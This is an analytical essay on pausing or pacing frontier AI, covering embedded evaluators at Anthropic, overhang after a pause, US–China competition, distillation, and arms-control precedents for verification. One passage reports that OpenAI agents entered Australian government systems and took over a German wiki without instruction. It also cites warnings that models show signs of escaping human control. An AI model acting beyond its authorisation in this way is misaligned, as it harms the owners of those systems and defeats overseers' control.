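Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in verifying any promise about pacing. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could observe models during development, follow the decisions behind them, and talk directly to staff. Outside testers who receive only a finished model don't have this access.

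On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In mid-October, it began giving a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

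*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, on roughly the same terms as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

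The first big test came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of its report and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

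Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because a detailed public account of how a company speeds up its research would speed up everyone else's. But rivals must then trust METR about what it saw. Trusting an evaluator can be enough for a simple question, such as whether a run began before an agreed date, because the evaluator can answer yes or no without revealing anything useful. It works less well for judging how fast a company is progressing, because experts may disagree about the same data. Secrecy is also partly a choice. Companies guarded their loss curves closely until OpenAI published its own, and Anthropic followed 12 days later.

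OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators as well, and METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident in August. Since then OpenAI has published unusually detailed measurements of its research, including the uncomfortable finding about chips moving from Astra to other models. These disclosures are valuable, but they are self-reports, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own logs and classifiers.

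#### The banking precedent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners are backed by law, as Karpf objected. Their record is another reason for caution. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades by its London office, even though one federal regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. Banks also have accounting standards that go back generations, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no standards yet for what they should see or how to report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

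An evaluator who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. But Accenture makes much of its money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a stake in the industry's success even without shares. Expertise is also scarce. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

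| Check | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre records | Where the chips are and the largest run they allow | What the chips are doing |
| Company reports | Large runs, incidents, test results | Whatever the company does not count or disclose |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken promises | Vague breaches, work that few people know about |
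| Embedded evaluators | Training runs, unreleased models, internal decisions | Promising ideas, single experiments among thousands |

Evaluators with good access could in principle see small experiments, but six people cannot follow the work of a whole research organisation and its agents. Even a larger team would struggle to predict which of a thousand experiments will matter. All four checks work best for big training runs, dates and totals, and worst for methods, which contribute roughly a threefold gain each year.

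### Would chips pile up during a pause?

Critics of a pause often say that it would only store up progress. Factories would keep delivering chips and researchers would keep finding methods, creating a stock of idle chips (a "hardware overhang") and of unused methods (an "algorithmic overhang"). Once the pause ended, developers could use everything at once, and capability would jump.

If chips still increase fourfold and methods still improve threefold during a one-year pause on larger training runs, as at the growth rates given earlier, the first run after the pause can have 12 times the effective compute of the last one before it. That only returns the developer to where it would have been without the pause. The world gains up to a year, but advances that would have come in several steps then arrive in one. Researchers lose the models in between, from which they might have learned what goes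 wrong. The developer also has four times as many chips as before the pause on which to run copies of whatever it builds.

For this to happen, companies have to keep buying chips at the old rate. In a short pause they probably would, because the largest technology companies have already committed trillions of dollars and could use the chips to serve customers. In a pause of several years this becomes less likely, since investors would have little reason to pay for data centres that nobody is allowed to use for training.

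Research on methods also has to continue at full speed, which it would not if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some gains appear only at larger scale. If chips and methods each contributed only a doubling during the year, the first run afterwards would have four times the effective compute instead of 12 times, leaving the developer about five months behind the old trend.

Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing down creates an overhang. Moving chips out of research leaves chips that a company can move back, and a waiting period leaves a finished model that nobody has yet used. A perplexity cap creates somewhat less of an overhang, because post-training can go on improving. They argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. That depends on how people use the time. A jump at the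 end might be worth accepting if safety researchers spent a year learning to detect deception in models, but it would not be if they spent the year waiting.

The leap would also require the limit to end all at once. Developers could agree to lift it in stages, for example by letting effective compute double every four months. That eightfold annual growth is slower than the old trend, so they would never catch up with it. Such a schedule would be hardest to enforce just after the pause, when companies had the most unused chips and the most to gain by moving early. Inspectors would need to have kept their chip records up to date throughout the pause, and evaluators would need to be in place before the first stage began.

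## Would a slowdown survive competition between countries?

No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, and American evaluators have no access to Chinese laboratories. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Many people conclude that China limits how far American developers can hold back, whatever they agree among themselves.

### The argument from the lead

Amodei argued in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects such projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they escaped those risks, he argues, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this argument,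 an American slowdown that went on too long would fail even as a safety measure, because a less careful developer would reach the dangerous capabilities first.

A country that loses its lead in AI might also be unable to regain it. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) points out that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so the country in second place might improve more slowly. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks that such a country might never catch up.

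Amodei wants a slowdown limited by the American lead over China, while David Sacks opposes the government imposing one at all. Sacks helped to write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, *Winning the Race*, and said at the time that the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power. In September 2026 he replied to Amodei that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks's two positions are consistent only if most companies would choose not to slow down, because if every American developer did so voluntarily, the lead over China would shrink just as fast as under a government order.

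Amodei's view has changed. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), in January he still thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. In early December he said he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

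### How long is the lead?

Amodei has put the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Both figures cover models that outsiders can test. Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models to themselves, their lead in research may be longer than it looks, unless Chinese companies are also holding models back.

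The gap in compute is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

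Chinese developers are finding uses for those chips all the same. DeepSeek said in December that its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). That is evidence about serving customers, which is easier than training a frontier model. But every customer served on a Huawei chip frees some Nvidia capacity for research.

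Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead that matters is in compute. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He reckons that this makes the American company only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips. If speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as those last two figures imply, an American company could halve its research compute and still be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival. It would have to give up about 70 per cent to lose its lead entirely.

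If that is right, the United States would lose little by pacing its research. But a country working 1.9 times as fast should add nearly 11 months to its lead every year, and Epoch AI's estimates don't show the lead growing anywhere near that fast. Parrack thinks compute matters more as AI does more of the research, so the effect may be only beginning. Another explanation is that Chinese developers get a good part of their progress from American ones.

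### What followers take from leaders

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than discovering how to get good answers through trial and error.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers measured the difference using two copies of an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the other on answers from R1, their own much larger model. The first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6 per cent. The researchers added that moving beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

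Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use by customers to build competing models.

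Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. A government that wants tighter controls has reason to stress copying, while engineers would like credit for their own work, some of which American developers have copied in turn.

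Followers also learn from papers, and from knowing that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. It did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

### Would the followers slow down too?

A slowdown can delay the frontier by longer than the lead if the followers lose some of what they were copying.

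Suppose that both countries advance at the same speed today, with the United States *L* months ahead, and that a share *k* of Chinese progress comes from copying American work. American developers then slow to a fraction *s* of their usual speed, and copying slows in step. Each month the lead shrinks by

(1 − *k*)(1 − *s*)

months. By the time it has gone, American developers are

*L* / (1 − *k*)

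months behind where they would have been. How sharply they slow affects how soon the lead runs out, but not the total delay. With a lead of seven months, the totals are:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | Delay before China draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months |

If copying accounts for half of Chinese progress, the American lead is long enough for the extra year that Amodei hopes for, but not for two. Nothing in the table comes close to the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires, which is why he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. The table also undercuts officials who oppose a slowdown, because the more of China's progress they attribute to distillation, the more room their argument leaves for American companies to slow down.

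These totals are probably too generous. Chinese developers have not yet absorbed everything American companies have done, so they could keep going at full speed until they had nearly caught up before slowing down. In that case the United States would get seven months, after which China would lead a slower race. Chinese companies could also move people from copying to original research, or their government could pool the country's compute in one project.

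The kind of slowdown matters too. Distillers can keep learning from a company's best model if the company trains new models more slowly but still sells that one, but they lose access at once if the company withholds it. Parrack warns that anyone who stole a model's weights could wipe out most of the lead overnight, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. He counts the time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

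Amodei wants the United States to slow down while tightening controls on chips, distillation and model weights. In terms of the formula, he wants to stop the copying rather than slow it. If half of Chinese progress depended on copying and the controls ended all of it, American developers could work at half speed indefinitely without losing ground. This makes strategic sense for the United States, but it is hard to present to China as an invitation to cooperate.

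### What the two governments have said and done

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) quotes Johnson and Bessent in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report also quotes Chinese experts who say that Amodei and his American opponents share the aim of containing China.

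China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down (Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang describes the plan accurately, though state media had obvious reasons to attack an American executive.

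Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington less than two weeks later. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American announcement calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump had agreed to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters afterwards that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

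The hotline could prevent a dangerous mistake, though it would not slow development. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems and took over a German software wiki without anyone telling them to. If such agents attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might well mistake the attack for a deliberate American operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That work would make such a mistake more likely.

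China has since said more about controlling AI at home. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reported that on 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi (2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither document offers to slow development, but the Qiushi essay makes it hard to claim that Chinese leaders have never heard of the danger.

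#### Chinese developers

The Global Times gathered a commentator and two researchers to answer Amodei, but none of them spoke for a company that trains frontier models. Chinese developers who discuss their pace in public tend to complain that they cannot go faster. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, partly because serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute.

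One Chinese developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), has signed a conditional promise to stop. It joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds each company would set for itself. Like the American promises, this one has no enforcement, but it shows that a Chinese company could accept the principle in public.

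### Amodei's ladder of agreements

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. A harder one would have both countries test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. In *Whether AI "Hits the Brakes", China Always Gets Dragged In*, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS he did not know whether such a limit was possible but that "we should try".

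The United States and China have already taken something like the first step. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, which is probably why they could agree.

Both sides could check much of the first two agreements on their own. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can download them and see whether they will help someone make a pathogen. The US government has already tested DeepSeek's models for security weaknesses. Chinese testers could do much the same with any American model sold to the public. Neither side could check models that companies keep for internal use or that armies order.

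A speed limit would apply mainly to work inside the companies, which neither country can observe. Amodei thinks each side would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But the limit would affect the leader and the follower differently. If both countries worked at half speed, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close. The United States would stay ahead for longer, and China would have agreed to remain second with the American chip controls still in force. A ceiling on capability, which would let China catch up, might appeal more to Beijing and less to Washington.

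### How good is the comparison with missiles?

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

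Like missile silos, data centres are large and hard to conceal, and a private research group could estimate the capacity of the one at Horinger. A cap on the number or size of AI data centres is the closest equivalent to the 1972 freeze, and it might fail in the same way. That agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Developers under a cap would likewise look for methods that get more capability from the same chips.

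Satellites cannot detect whether a company is using its newest model to improve the next one, so later treaties that relied on inspectors are a better precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, to check what came out. An AI version would put Chinese evaluators in San Francisco and American ones in Hangzhou. They would need far more access than the missile inspectors had, because they would have to check things such as research plans and training code, which are also what each country least wants the other to copy. Even METR, an American group that Anthropic had invited in, could not publish much of its best evidence.

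A missile also does not help anyone design the next one, and an inspector who discovered an undeclared silo could usually report it long before it changed the balance of power. But if Brose is right that AI leads compound, a country that cheated for six months could gain a permanent advantage, so inspectors would have to catch violations within weeks.

The comparison with arms control is most useful as evidence that enemies can make such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union let in each other's inspectors while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal, but as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention it lets international inspectors into its chemical plants.

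### Could the two countries trust an agreement?

A good deal of history supports the sceptics. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring larger military rewards and would be harder to detect. In a column, Thiessen argues that a nuclear-style freeze would give Beijing the advantage. A Chinese official could make the same argument about Washington, whose president has said he intends to stay ahead.

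Other writers think both countries have less to gain from racing than they suppose. Bauschard asks what the United States is meant to lead in, since a country can be ahead on model tests while another has more factories, drones or engineers. Only a specific gap, such as a cyberattack the other side cannot stop, changes what one country can do to the other. He also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. "Race"* (2026) argues that the first country to invent something rarely wins.

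A very large American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, home of the chip maker TSMC, or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A slower and more visible American programme would give China less reason to panic.

Shared danger helps sustain a slowdown only if both governments believe in it. An AI system that nobody controlled would threaten the Communist Party at least as much as Anthropic's shareholders, and the party has always been wary of things it does not control. If leaders in both countries took the Qiushi essay's warning seriously, each would have a selfish reason to hold back as long as the other did. Xi's public remarks are closer to that position than Trump's, although Xi gives up nothing by talking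 about human control while China is behind.

Agreement on the lower steps of Amodei's ladder therefore looks possible within a year or two, since neither country would lose much and each could do some of the checking itself. A speed limit looks unlikely while Trump thinks the fears are overblown. An alarming incident could change his mind faster than diplomats could, but they would need to have a proposal ready by then.

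The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* would go further and empower a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. Even governments that intend to race could agree to prepare for verification, because doing so does not commit either country to accepting a limit.

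Lifland would have the United States pause before China does, while Amodei would have it pause only when China does. A three-month American pause would show whether China would respond by racing, and it would use up at most three months of the American lead. The United States could also end the pause at any time. Amodei's approach avoids that loss, but if China also waits for proof before it acts, neither country will ever pause.
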